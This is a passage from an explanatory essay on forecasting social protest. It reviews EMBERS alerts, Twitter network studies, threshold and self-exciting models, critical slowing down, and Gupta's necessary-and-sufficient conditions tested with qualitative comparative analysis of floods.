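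The next day about 550,000 people took part, 110,000 of them in Paris, according to the interior minister's figures in Xinhua's *Manifestations en France* (2026). That leaves 440,000 outside the capital, four times the top of the police range. The CGT, a large union confederation, put the national total at 800,000. The marchers included farmers, climate activists, unions and students, who made demands about fuel prices, the cost of living, education and public services.

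A program that reads notices could have forecast the date a month ahead without any information about V2. But in September the same evidence would also have been consistent with a hoax, and *Le Monde*'s headline called its article the story of a rumour. To judge how far to trust a viral date, a forecaster would need a list of such dates that includes those on which nobody came, much as a forecaster who uses trigger events needs a list that includes price rises people accepted.

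The unions' decision to join may be a better signal than the video, because unions have members and experience running marches. Dekens similarly argues that shared locations and logistics among previously separate groups are a stronger warning sign than more views on social media. But this sign seems to have come late in France, and even the police, who knew about it, badly underestimated the turnout.

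### Whom to watch in a network

V2 was an outsider who started something that others made large. Sandra González-Bailón and three colleagues found a similar division of labour in Spain's protests of May 2011. In *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network* (2011), they tracked 87,569 Twitter users and 581,750 protest messages over 30 days. They knew whom each user followed and when each user first posted about the protests, so they could identify people who joined before most of the accounts they followed did. They also identified the users whose messages set off the longest chains of further messages.

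They measured how central a user was by removing the least connected users in stages, first those with one connection, then those left with fewer than three, and so on until only a densely connected core remained. The users who set off long chains tended to be near the core. The early participants had no typical position, so a forecaster could not have identified them from the structure of the network. Watching the thousand best-connected accounts would have been a reasonable way to tell whether the protest was spreading, but a poor way to detect its start.

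*The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests* (2015), by Pablo Barberá, González-Bailón and others, applied the same method of peeling away users to several protests, including the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul. Users at the edge of the network each posted little, but there were so many that together they posted about as much as the core and greatly extended the reach of the core's messages. A forecaster who watched only the core would therefore miss about half the messages. The periphery mattered less in two sets of tweets unrelated to mass protest.

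*Spontaneous Collective Action*, by Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld (2017), compared Twitter posts from known locations with daily street protests in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa over 14 months of 2010 and 2011. Changes in the level of protest followed the activity of people with few connections. The activity of the best-connected users had no such effect, and there was some evidence that their attempts to mobilise people led to fewer protests. An earlier paper by Steinert-Threlkeld and three colleagues, *Online social networks and offline protest* (2015), used 13.8 million tweets from the same countries and found more protests on days after people had concentrated on the same hashtags.

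For a forecaster, this suggests measuring whether a large sample of ordinary users is starting to talk about the same thing. A list of famous activists would be less useful, at least for the Arab uprisings. However, few Twitter users share their location, and those who do may not resemble other protesters. The researchers also looked for associations within the period they studied, and did not test whether the periphery's tweets would have improved forecasts of later protests. To be useful, forecasts based on today's tweets would also need to be more accurate than forecasts that assume tomorrow will be like today.

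The findings also seem to conflict with Waldherr and colleagues' study of police killings, in which waves of tweets were larger when accounts with many followers joined early. Both could be true if prominent accounts draw attention to an issue and less prominent people decide whether to protest. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in country, period and what they counted.

According to Muthiah and colleagues, EMBERS's Twitter models identified López as a major leader of Venezuela's 2014 protests. The alert for Caracas on 18 February lists the "major players" as the Venezuelan opposition leader, students, President Nicolás Maduro and López. Maduro was the target of the protests, so the software had listed the names that came up without identifying who was leading whom. The alert also included supporters' plan to march to the interior ministry that day, which was much more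 useful for the forecast than the list of names.

### When a leader disappears

If leaders drive protest, arresting them should reduce it, but detaining leaders did not end protests in Venezuela or Bangladesh. López surrendered to the authorities on 18 February 2014, the day for which EMBERS had forecast the Caracas protest, and protests continued into March. In Bangladesh, police held six coordinators of the student movement in late July 2024, and on 28 July the six read out a statement calling off the protests. Other coordinators rejected the statement, and Sheikh Hasina fell from power on 5 August.

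An arrest can also start a wave of protest. When Russia arrested the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on 17 January 2021, his allies called protests for 23 January, and people came out in more than a hundred cities. Police detained thousands, and in early February his allies suspended the street protests. A forecaster who treated the arrest as a trigger would have correctly predicted the January protests but missed their suspension a few weeks later.

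These famous cases probably make leaders look more replaceable than they are, because movements that collapsed after an arrest are less likely to become famous. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel (2020) made a more systematic comparison in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, using more than 300 million tweets as well as Google searches from 2010 to 2017. Prominent Saudis whom the government had imprisoned for online dissent criticised it less after their release. Their followers criticised it more, some by calling for a change of regime, and other prominent Saudis were not deterred. This is better evidence than a handful of uprisings, but it concerns online dissent, which need not lead to marches in a country where street protest is rare and dangerous.

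Forecasters are safest treating a leader's arrest as a dated event that makes protest more likely in the short term, if supporters have the means to call a protest. An arrest is weak evidence that protest will fade.

### The cost of watching people

Forecasters who rely on opinion leaders have to track named people, many of whom have done nothing illegal, whereas they can measure food prices without watching anyone in particular. Grill (2021), in *Future Protest Made Risky*, reviewed 53 research papers on predicting unrest from online data and 51 other documents, such as company web pages. Grill found that the protesters' point of view was almost entirely absent, and that most of the papers did not discuss harm to them. The expected users were mainly police, security agencies and large companies, and researchers often presented all protest, including peaceful protest and strikes, as a risk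 to manage. One paper suggested that predictions could help police to "completely stop such activity".

Some of the harm Grill describes has already happened. Police in the United States reportedly used social media tools from two companies, Geofeedia and MediaSonar, to track and arrest Black Lives Matter protesters. Both companies lost access to platform data after criticism from the American Civil Liberties Union. Grill calls for an end to this kind of research and to governments' use of it, but accepts that forecasts could have legitimate uses, such as uncovering human rights abuses.

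In 2016, Muthiah and colleagues defended their work by arguing that protests show a government what its citizens care about most, because people have to give something up to take part, unlike when they answer a poll. They say a government that knows a protest is coming can deal with the grievance first, and the organisers may then cancel the protest. They accept that democratic and undemocratic governments could both abuse forecasts, but argue that the remedy is accountable government, "not outlawing science". They add that dictatorships often fail to negotiate because they don't know what people really think, so better information might help some of them move towards democracy.

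Grill replies that protest is usually not a failure of communication. Organisers have often told the authorities what they want and been refused, and they protest to put pressure on them. Brazil's 2013 fare rise fits this account, since the authorities reversed it only after protests. Governments also have strong reasons to prevent protest instead of answering it. Muthiah and colleagues note that 17 Latin American presidents resigned or were impeached under pressure from demonstrations between 1985 and 2011. The defence describes what a well-meaning government could do with a forecast, and neither side offers evidence of what governments have done with EMBERS's alerts.

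Prevention also makes forecasts harder to score. Suppose a system issues 100 warnings and 80 would have come true. If the police use them to detain the organisers of 20 of those protests, and half of the 20 never take place, precision falls from 80% to 70%, although the warnings were right about what people had planned. A model trained on this record would give too little weight to the detained organisers' calls to protest. If an arrest instead leads to a larger protest, as Navalny's did, the forecast will look better than it was.

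Governments act on expectations of protest, with or without forecasting software. Rory Truex (2019), in *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*, found that Chinese authorities detained more dissidents around politically sensitive dates. A forecast that lists the people likely to be involved would make such detentions easier.

It would also add little to the forecast. Most of the evidence that organisers help comes from public announcements, and software can extract a time and place from these without keeping records on whoever posted them. The network studies suggest that a list of prominent people is a poor guide to who will start a protest. EMBERS's scoring gave no points for naming leaders, so including López's name in the alert could not have raised its score.

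## Why does one spark spread and another die out?

Everyone who heard about the call to protest on 17 October had to decide whether to go. A march is safer and more likely to achieve something when many people take part, so each person's choice depends on what others do. A small difference at the start can therefore lead to a large difference in turnout.

### A crowd of 100

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled the choice to join in collective behaviour by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but the model also fits strikes, voting and walking out of a boring lecture.

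Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would break a window, nobody would be willing to join a single rioter, and the riot would end there. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, a change too small for a survey to detect. Granovetter expects that newspapers would describe the first crowd, in which all 100 people riot, as radicals, and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

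The general rule uses F(x), the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at or below x. If a share r has joined so far, the share in the next round is F(r), because those are the people for whom r is enough. The crowd stops growing when

F(r) = r

In the changed crowd, the riot stops when 1% have joined, because only 1% have thresholds at or below 1%. But the equation also holds when everyone has joined. If one of the two people with threshold 2 happened to break a window too, the other would join, then the person with threshold 3, and eventually everyone. This helps to explain the surprising finding by Macy and Evtushenko (2020) that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make threshold cascades less sensitive to the exact make-up of the crowd, and so more predictable.

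Granovetter found the same fragility when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, rather than being spread one person to each. By the rule above, a standard deviation of 12 gives about four rioters and one of 12.5 gives nearly 100, with the jump at about 12.2. Friendships also affect who joins. If people count each friend as two strangers, someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters among 100 people will join when 15 of the rioters are among that person's 20 friends, because the weighted count is 63 out of 120. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the original crowd, the most common result was a single rioter.

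A forecaster who knew every city resident's threshold, the share of a crowd that must be rioting before that person joins in, could still be badly wrong about the next crowd. Suppose that 1% of residents have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and that 100 of them gather at random. There is a 37% chance that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of 0%, and a 14% chance that exactly one person does but nobody has a threshold of 1%. So at least half of such gatherings would produce no more than one rioter, even though all the crowds were drawn from the same residents.

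The forecaster could still estimate the risk over many gatherings, as with the many potential triggers in a tense country. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one gathering has a 10% risk and a city with ten has a 65% risk of at least one large riot (1 − 0.9^10). Granovetter suggests this may be why American cities with larger Black populations had more racial disorders between 1961 and 1968, while few other features of a city seemed to matter.

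### Opinions that people hide

Thresholds are hard to measure, especially under repression. Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes a private preference, which a person would express in a secret ballot, from a public preference, which the person declares to others. Someone who dislikes the government but praises it gains safety and social approval but sacrifices personal integrity. As more people openly support the opposition, siding with it becomes more rewarding. The people who hate the government most switch first, which makes it easier for the next group to switch.

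Until then, nobody knows how close the country is to revolution. In a study from September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, the CIA judged his position to be very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

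Kuran measures a country's readiness for revolution on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that nobody openly supports the opposition, but that everyone would eventually switch to it if people came to expect more than 20% support. Subtracting the 20-point push needed from the possible 100-point shift gives 80 points, or a revolutionary potential of 0.8. In another country, also with no open support, the opposition would need 50% expected support and would end up with 80%, so the potential is only 0.3. The two countries look the same from outside. To calculate their potential, a forecaster would need to know people's private opinions and what they expect to gain or lose by declaring them.

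In this model, growing discontent can raise a country's potential for revolution but cannot start one by itself. In one of Kuran's examples, 20% of people agree completely with the opposition, but nobody says so because each would be speaking out alone. Something, such as a split in the ruling elite, has to change what people expect others to do or what they gain by taking sides. If Kuran is right, even a perfect measure of grievance would not be enough to predict when a revolution will start.

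Kuran deliberately studied revolutions that surprised people (France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1979), so his cases cannot show how often surprise is unavoidable. His theory is also difficult to refute, because almost any quiet dictatorship could have a high potential for revolution. It applies less to democracies. Brazilians in 2013 could complain about bus fares without fear, although they still couldn't know how many others would march.

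### What the Leipzig marches revealed

Protest makes people's views public. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Susanne Lohmann (1994) studied 42 mass Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. In Lohmann's account, the marches made public hidden information about the regime, which affected who turned out next and what happened politically.

East Germany had seen no mass demonstrations since the authorities crushed a revolt in 1953. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, about 1,200 people gathered at Leipzig's St Nicholas Church on 4 September 1989, with banners calling for an open country. From 25 September people marched on 13 Mondays in a row, and on 6 November more than 300,000 took part. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later. A key date was 9 October, when thousands filled Karl Marx Square. Opp, Voss and Gern argue in *Origins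 of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995) that no group had organised the gathering and that the authorities did not try to break it up.

Each Monday, people learned how many others were willing to oppose the government publicly and how the police had treated them. Outsiders could learn this too. A forecaster would have had little to go on in August, but by mid-October would have had weekly turnout figures and the peaceful outcome of 9 October. Even then, the size of the next march was uncertain. A forecaster who assumed that each Monday would be like the last would have correctly predicted that people would march, but would have underestimated the crowds while they were growing and overestimated them after 6 November.

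A worked example in Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) shows why knowing people's costs and benefits may not be enough. Ten people would each gain 1 if the regime fell, and it falls if at least three of them revolt. Each knows only their own cost of taking part, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A person joins if the cost is lower than the chance that their own participation will be decisive. That chance depends on how likely the others are to join, and three levels of participation are consistent with it:

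| Chance that each person joins | Average number who join | Chance that at least three join |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 3.6% | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| 28.2% | 2.8 | 57% |

The ten people have the same things to gain and lose in every row, and only their expectations of each other differ. A forecaster therefore has to find out what people expect their neighbours to do, and those expectations can change overnight.

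Surveying people after a protest doesn't reliably show what they believed at the time. Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and a large share said they had believed that their own participation made a difference. Lohmann objects that by then they knew the protests had succeeded, and might have answered differently if the revolution had failed.

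### Protests that lead to more protests

Self-exciting models use only the dates of past protests, not data on what people privately think, and they assume that each protest temporarily raises the chance of more. The usual version is the Hawkes process, which researchers also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. It adds a constant background rate of protest to a boost from each recent protest, and the boosts fade with time.

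The key number is n, the average number of follow-up protests that each protest directly causes. One spark leads to n follow-ups on average, these lead to n × n more, and so on. If n is below 1, the average total, including the spark, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

If n is above 1, the expected total grows without limit and a wave can run away, at least until it runs out of people. Even with n close to 1, though, many sparks come to nothing. If follow-ups occur independently and at random, the share of sparks with no follow-up at all is e^(−n):

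| Follow-ups per protest (n) | Average total per spark | Sparks with no follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |

When each protest triggers 0.9 others on average (n = 0.9), more than half of all sparks end after one or two protests, but a few very large waves raise the average to ten protests. Identical sparks in the same country can therefore end very differently by chance. Small errors in estimating n matter a great deal near 1, because the average wave size doubles when n rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

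For major unrest, n seems to be low. In the IMF's index, a country's risk of another event is about three percentage points a month higher for six months after an event, which adds up to 0.18 further events. Even if the first event caused all of them, a spark would lead to only about 1.2 events on average, including itself. Small protests within a country may spread more easily. But protests also cluster because they share a cause. If a fuel price rise leads drivers in ten cities to strike in the same week, fitting a self-exciting model may wrongly suggest that the early strikes caused the later ones.

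Subramanian and Titus (2017), in *A Generative Stochastic Graphical Model for Simulating Social Protest*, include outside triggers in a model meant to help government analysts explore what might happen over the next several months or year. An analyst lists possible triggers, such as a corruption scandal or a recession, and estimates how likely each is, when it might happen and how long people would remember it. The analyst also lists protest groups, each of which protests at some background rate even without a trigger. A protest by one group can raise the rate of protest in that group or in others, but only while a trigger that matters to the protesting group is active. If two kinds of trigger are active, each adds a separate boost.

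Suppose that with one trigger active, each protest raises a group's rate by 0.3 protests a week, and this boost falls steadily to zero over four weeks. The average number of direct follow-ups, n, is then 0.3 × 4 / 2 = 0.6, so if the trigger stays active, a protest leads to an average of 2.5 events, counting itself. With two such triggers active, n is 1.2 and protests can keep multiplying. With none, n is zero and a protest remains isolated. The model can therefore reproduce a pattern like Brazil's in 2013, when police violence gave people a further reason to protest on top of the fare rise.

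Subramanian and Titus built an example with 18 Brazilian protest groups and triggers such as transport costs, austerity and police violence. When a simulated year includes a large protest, the analyst can trace it back through the groups and triggers that led to it. But the trigger probabilities come partly from the analyst's own beliefs, and the switch from n = 0 to n = 0.6 is an assumption of the model. The simulation shows what a theory of triggers implies but doesn't test whether the theory forecasts real protests better than a base-rate model.

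### Cascades on Twitter

*Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades* (Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea of spread on real protests, using the same approach as EMBERS's activity-cascade model. A follower's tweet joined a cascade if it came within a set time, usually four hours, of the tweet before it. The team also built cascades from mentions and retweets. They used a 10% sample of tweets from Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela, 353 million in all, and kept only those with at least three terms from a list of about 900 related to protest.

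They first worked out when cascades must stay small. The condition is

α × ρ < δ

Here α is the tweeting rate of the most active user, ρ (the spectral radius) measures how densely the users are connected, and δ is the rate at which a tweet stops prompting others. If a tweet's influence lasts four hours on average, δ is 0.25 per hour. If everyone in a network has 50 mutual followers, ρ is 50. When each person tweets about protest once every 250 hours, α × ρ is 0.2, which is less than δ, and cascades fade. When they tweet once every 150 hours, α × ρ is 0.33, and a large cascade becomes possible. This condition is close to the rule for n, since each tweet would prompt on average 0.8 others in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

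Exceeding the limit doesn't guarantee a large cascade. The team derived a stricter condition that does. It requires every group of users up to a certain size to have enough followers outside the group, tweeting often enough, to replace tweets faster than the tweets lose their influence. The proof that cascades stay small covers only networks in which people follow each other.

To check the theory, Cadena and colleagues took the users from ten large Mexican cascades and simulated random tweeting at different rates. In most of the ten networks, cascades stayed tiny up to a certain rate and then suddenly became large, as the theory predicts. But when they removed tweets or users at random from real cascades, the size changed gradually. They suggest that the real cascades behaved differently because real users tweet at very different rates.

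To forecast protests, the team measured the size, duration and growth of each day's cascades and used lasso to choose the most useful measures. They trained the model on data from November 2012 to early November 2013 and tested it on the next 21 days. Its forecast of whether there would be a protest was right on 20 days in Mexico (95%) and 16 days each in Brazil and Venezuela (76%). It did better than a model that used only whether there had been a protest the day before and one that counted protest-related words. This is some evidence that the way a topic spreads adds information beyond the number of tweets. However, 21 days is a very short test, and the team reported each model's results at the cut-off that gave it the highest accuracy.

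The most ambitious test was Brazil in June 2013, when a wave of protests surprised almost everyone. With a model trained on data up to the end of May, the team reported 25 correct alerts out of 26, an accuracy of 83% and an AUC of 0.86. But Brazil had protests on 29 of the 30 days, so warning every day would have been right 97% of the time. The scores imply that the model missed four days of protest and gave a false alarm on the only quiet day. The AUC also depends entirely on that day, which the model rated less likely to have protests than 25 of the other 29. More encouragingly, the forecast probabilities peaked on days when protests became nationwide and violent.

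A cascade can also form without people influencing each other. The team did not require followers to repeat or answer the original message, so thousands of people reacting separately to the same television news could form one. In January 2013, for example, tweets about a nightclub fire that killed 231 people in Santa Maria, Brazil, became part of a large cascade, and 35,000 people marched there the next day. The tweets were a useful warning whether the marchers were responding to Twitter or to the fire. The way discussion spreads may also help forecasters identify triggers that will not lead to protest. *Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events* (2012) used its spread across blogs to separate triggers that led to protest from those that did not, and made no mistakes in a small set of cases.

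### Calm and turbulent phases

Threshold and self-exciting models both imply that a country can be close to a tipping point, which physicists call a critical point, without showing it. In *Signs of criticality in social explosions*, Beiró, Chung and colleagues (2023) report signs of criticality in social demonstrations and argue that near the critical point a small disturbance can set off a nationwide chain reaction.

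In *Phase Transitions of Civil Unrest across Countries and Time* (2023), the systems scientist Dan Braha draws on a model that works like a forest fire. Social, economic and political stress slowly builds up in a country's regions and makes them susceptible to unrest. Occasionally unrest breaks out in a susceptible region and can spread to others. If few regions are susceptible, the unrest dies out quickly, even when there are triggers and it is highly infectious. Once the number of susceptible regions passes a critical level, they form a large connected cluster, and unrest can spread through most of the country. The unrest then dies down, and stress builds up again.

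Braha looked for such calm and turbulent phases in records of riots, general strikes, demonstrations, revolutions and other unrest in 170 countries from 1946 to 2017. The study used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each country is in one of several unobserved phases. The amount of unrest varies around a different average in each phase, and each year a country has a fixed chance of moving to another phase. Braha compares phases to climate and individual bursts of unrest to weather, since a calm phase can contain a bad year. The best model had two phases for 81 countries, and data simulated from the models resembled the real records.

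That makes phases plausible, but Braha did not use the model to forecast and accepts that mechanisms other than a slow build-up of stress could produce the same pattern. The model would also predict onsets poorly, because nothing in it represents the stress that is supposed to be building up. If a calm country has a 5% chance of becoming turbulent each year, the forecast is 5% in both the first calm year and the twentieth. The model can identify that a country has probably entered a turbulent phase and estimate how long that phase is likely to last, much as a good base-rate model does.

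### Slow recovery as a warning sign

A forecaster who wants to detect the build-up itself might look for critical slowing down. In theory, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks. Suppose that half of any rise in public anger remains after each day, so that only 13% is left after three days. Closer to the tipping point, 90% might remain after each day, leaving 73% after three days. In principle, a forecaster could see this change in two statistics without knowing anyone's threshold. Autocorrelation, the similarity between one day's value and the next, should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Variance should rise to about four times its earlier level, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. Slater (2012), in *Early Warning Signals of Tipping-Points in Blog Posts*, applied the method to blog sentiment.

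The most relevant test, *Critical Slowing Down of Societal Anger predicts Peaks of Social Movement Activity*, analysed about 60 million tweets with the hashtag #BlackLivesMatter from 2015 to 2020. Before peaks in activity, anger in the tweets had higher autocorrelation, as the theory predicts, but lower variance, which contradicts the theory. The paper interprets this combination as a sign of delayed recovery and steadier emotion.

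The average level of anger over the previous one to 30 days did not help predict surges. This casts doubt on forecasting protest by measuring anger, though everyone in the sample was already tweeting about the movement. The time since the last surge, which a base-rate model would use, was a consistent predictor.

The warning signs had little forecasting power. Their AUC for separating surges from other days ranged from 0.50 to 0.59, depending on how many days of tweets the researchers used to calculate them. The best score came from a window of about 170 days. A ten-day window scored 0.58, but there the surges followed lower autocorrelation, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The scores also appear to come from the same data used to fit the models, so they probably overstate how well the method would forecast later surges.

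A surge of tweets doesn't necessarily mean a large street protest, either. Across the 221 days with estimates of street turnout, the number of tweets and the number of protesters correlated at only 0.23, so tweets accounted for about 5% of the variation in turnout.

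## What would necessary and sufficient conditions for a protest require?

Warning signs such as slow recovery could at best show that a protest has become more likely. In 2014, Ramakrishnan and colleagues hoped for something stronger and raised the question of necessary and sufficient conditions. Dipak Gupta, a political scientist on the EMBERS team, had proposed an answer in 2013.

### Gupta's scheme

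For Gupta, the necessary condition is a shared grievance, which may be economic, political, ethnic, religious or environmental. Anger alone doesn't cause a protest, so the sufficient condition is someone who channels it. Gupta calls these people political entrepreneurs, and they lead parties, labour and student unions, NGOs or religious orders. They give their followers an account of who has been wronged, who is to blame and what the threat is, then call for a particular action, sometimes with a time and place. A movement also needs a trigger event to begin. One of Gupta's examples is Istanbul, where discontent was widespread but a forecaster could not have known that cutting down trees in a park near Taksim Square would set off protests.

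Read strictly, these claims conflict, because a trigger can't be necessary if a leader's call guarantees a protest. The scheme makes more sense if grievance, leaders and a trigger are each necessary and only the three together are sufficient. A single protest that lacked one of them would then be a counterexample.

Protesters nearly always have a grievance. But if the protest is the only evidence of the grievance, the claim that protest requires one is true by definition and useless for forecasting. When researchers measure discontent separately, they find exceptions. In the survey data from 84 countries, nonviolent protest was most common where average dissatisfaction was low but opinion was polarised.

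Protests without leaders are easier to find. According to Opp, Voss and Gern, no group organised the gathering in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. Unanswered calls to protest count against the claim that leaders are sufficient. In early February 2011, Facebook pages called for a "day of rage" in Syria and hardly anyone came. Mass protests began in mid-March, after the authorities arrested schoolboys in Deraa for anti-government graffiti. This fits quite well with the version of the scheme in which the conditions are sufficient only together, since the call failed before there was a trigger, but it rules out the version in which leaders alone are sufficient.

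The mothers of Argentina's disappeared protest every week without a new trigger. If the original disappearances, decades ago, still count as the trigger, then every protest has one, and requiring a trigger excludes nothing.

### What a condition is worth as an alarm

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), a paper on explaining the outputs of machine-learning models, gives definitions that apply directly to forecasting. The probability that a condition is sufficient is the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome, which is the same calculation as precision. The probability that it is necessary is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the condition, which is the same calculation as recall. An alarm that sounds whenever a necessary condition is present therefore never misses a protest, so its recall is 100%. An alarm based on a sufficient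 condition is never false, so its precision is 100%.

An indicator with perfect recall can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 60 uprisings occur in 1,000 country-years, and that grievance is high in 400 of them. Even if every uprising falls within the 400, an alarm raised whenever grievance is high is right only 15% of the time (60 of 400). The AUC would be 0.82, which looks respectable. A forecaster who gave a 15% chance to the 400 and zero to the rest would have a Brier score of 0.051, compared with 0.056 for giving 6% to every country-year. The main benefit is that the indicator reliably rules out uprisings in the other 600.

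Further necessary conditions would narrow the list, as in this invented continuation of the example:

| Alarm sounds when there is | Alarms | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High grievance | 400 | 60 | 15% | 100% |
| High grievance and an organised opposition | 200 | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Both of these and a trigger event | 100 | 60 | 60% | 100% |
| A sufficient condition that is not necessary | 12 | 12 | 100% | 20% |

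The third alarm would be excellent if every condition were measured perfectly. If the indicator for each condition independently missed one uprising in ten, the three together would catch only about 73% of uprisings (0.9³). Waiting for the trigger would also shorten the warning from a year to perhaps a few days. An exact condition can also be useless in practice because nobody can observe it, as with the full set of people's thresholds in Granovetter's model.

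A condition can also have perfect recall for trivial reasons. Every country that has an uprising has a capital city, so having a capital is necessary in this sense. The standard measures don't detect this because they ignore cases where both the condition and the outcome are absent. De Souter (2023), in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*, proposes additional measures that count these cases. One is the share of quiet cases in which the condition is absent, which in the example is 64% for high grievance (600 of 940) and zero for having a capital.

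Gupta said that EMBERS had captured the words that signify necessary and sufficient conditions for a protest. By Gupta's figures, 378 of the system's 404 warnings in July 2013 matched a protest, a precision of 94%. The ten countries had 895 protests that month, so recall was 42%. The words were therefore closer to a sufficient condition than a necessary one. But matches were easy because protests were frequent. All 41 warnings for Mexico were correct, and the country had 166 protests that month.

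### Several combinations, each of them enough

A more plausible claim is that a condition holds with high probability. EMBERS's planned-protest model came close to this, with 97% precision for calls on Twitter.

There are also several routes to a protest. The philosopher J. L. Mackie developed this idea in the 1960s with the example of a house fire started by a short circuit. The short circuit isn't enough by itself, because there must also be something flammable nearby and no sprinkler. It isn't necessary for fires in general either, since a dropped cigarette can start one. But this particular combination would not have caused a fire without it. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Brazil's fare rise in 2013 could be one. Most fare rises don't lead to protests, and many protests have nothing to do with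 fares, but Brazil's may have completed a combination that already included anger about corruption and public spending.

If causes work this way, testing them one at a time can be misleading. In *The Hunger Games*, Abbs expected nonviolent protest to be less likely where the government excludes an ethnic group from power, because people there find it harder to organise across ethnic lines. A sharp rise in food prices hurts everyone, so it could overcome the division. In Bosnia in 2014, protesters used the slogan "We are hungry in three languages". Using data on small grid squares across 41 African countries from 1990 to 2008, Abbs found that food price spikes made nonviolent action more likely in excluded and ethnically diverse places. A model that gave exclusion a single fixed weight could miss this. Still, Abbs did not find a combination that guarantees protest.

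Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method developed by the sociologist Charles Ragin, searches for combinations of conditions that guarantee an outcome, or nearly guarantee it. The researcher answers a few yes-or-no questions about each case. Software groups the cases by their answers, finds the groups in which the outcome always or almost always occurs, and removes any condition that makes no difference. Ragin describes two measures of the result in *Set Relations in Social Research*. Consistency is the share of cases with the combination that have the outcome, and coverage is the share of outcomes that the combination accounts for. For yes-or-no conditions, these are the same as precision and recall, respectively.

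### What followed 92 floods

In *First comes the river, then comes the conflict?* (2021), Ide, Kristensen and Bartusevičius used QCA to study 92 severe floods in 40 countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia from 2015 to 2018. They counted a flood as leading to unrest if ACLED recorded a protest or riot in the flooded area within two months and explicitly linked it to the flood. Twenty-two floods (24%) met this test. In northern Nigeria in August 2018, for example, hundreds of people protested against inadequate government help after a flood that killed 108. The data also include the 70 floods without recorded unrest, which a tracker of successful triggers would leave out.

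Ide and colleagues asked five questions about each flood:

- Did more than 35 million people live in the flooded area?
- Did the country have genuinely competitive elections?
- Did the area include an ethnic group excluded from political power?
- Did the flood kill at least 100 people or displace at least 30,000?
- Was the country's income per person above $2,000?

No condition met the usual standard for necessity, which is presence in at least 90% of cases with the outcome. Democracy came closest, at 19 of the 22 floods that led to unrest (86%). The sufficient combinations were a large population and democracy with either an excluded ethnic group or a heavy toll. All 14 floods with one of these combinations led to unrest, giving a consistency of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.64. Income made no difference.

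These would be outstanding scores for a forecast, and chance alone is unlikely to produce 14 out of 14 when only a quarter of floods led to unrest. But Ide and colleagues chose the cut-off of 35 million after seeing that unrest rose steeply above it in the same data, and they chose the two-month window similarly. Only large countries can have 35 million people in a flooded area, so the 14 cases may describe a few large democracies more than a general rule. Areas with that many people also have more potential protesters, and a base-rate model might have identified them without data on exclusion or the flood's toll. The main result was identical in nine of 14 alternative versions of the analysis and overlapped closely in the other five, which is reassuring about the individual choices, but Ide and colleagues did not test the rule on later floods.

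The role of democracy is also uncertain. Ide and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect differences in reporting, because autocracies often suppress news of dissent. Studies of similar disasters also disagree about whether democracy makes conflict more or less likely. Ide and colleagues' earlier paper, *Pathways to Water Conflict during Drought in the MENA Region*, used the same method to study protests and other small conflicts over water, and they count it among the studies that find autocracies more prone to conflict.

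Researchers have also used QCA to study disputes much more like a local protest. *To Act or Not to Act* compares 20 American communities facing controversial proposals for large energy projects, and finds that protest movements emerged in only ten. One of the patterns, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *What Makes People Mobilize*, was that communities without similar industry already were more likely to mobilise. *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, a book about communities in the same position, reports very little opposition overall and criticises the field for studying mainly successful struggles. The communities that did not protest matter as much to Gupta's scheme as those that did, because they had an obvious potential grievance and mostly did nothing.

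### How chance can look like a sufficient condition

Braumoeller (2017), in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, points out that QCA was not designed as a statistical technique, so it has no built-in way to tell a real pattern from a coincidence. The problem is serious in small studies. Suppose a researcher uses four yes-or-no conditions, which make 16 combinations, and has two cases of each. If protest follows a quarter of cases purely at random, the chance that at least one combination looks perfectly sufficient is

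1 − (1 − 0.25²)^16 = 64%

Researchers often require two or three cases before they trust a combination. *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016) examines how well that rule and a high consistency score protect against spurious results. In this example, a minimum of two cases doesn't help. A minimum of five would, since the chance of five protests in a row is about one in a thousand, but 16 combinations would then need at least 80 cases.

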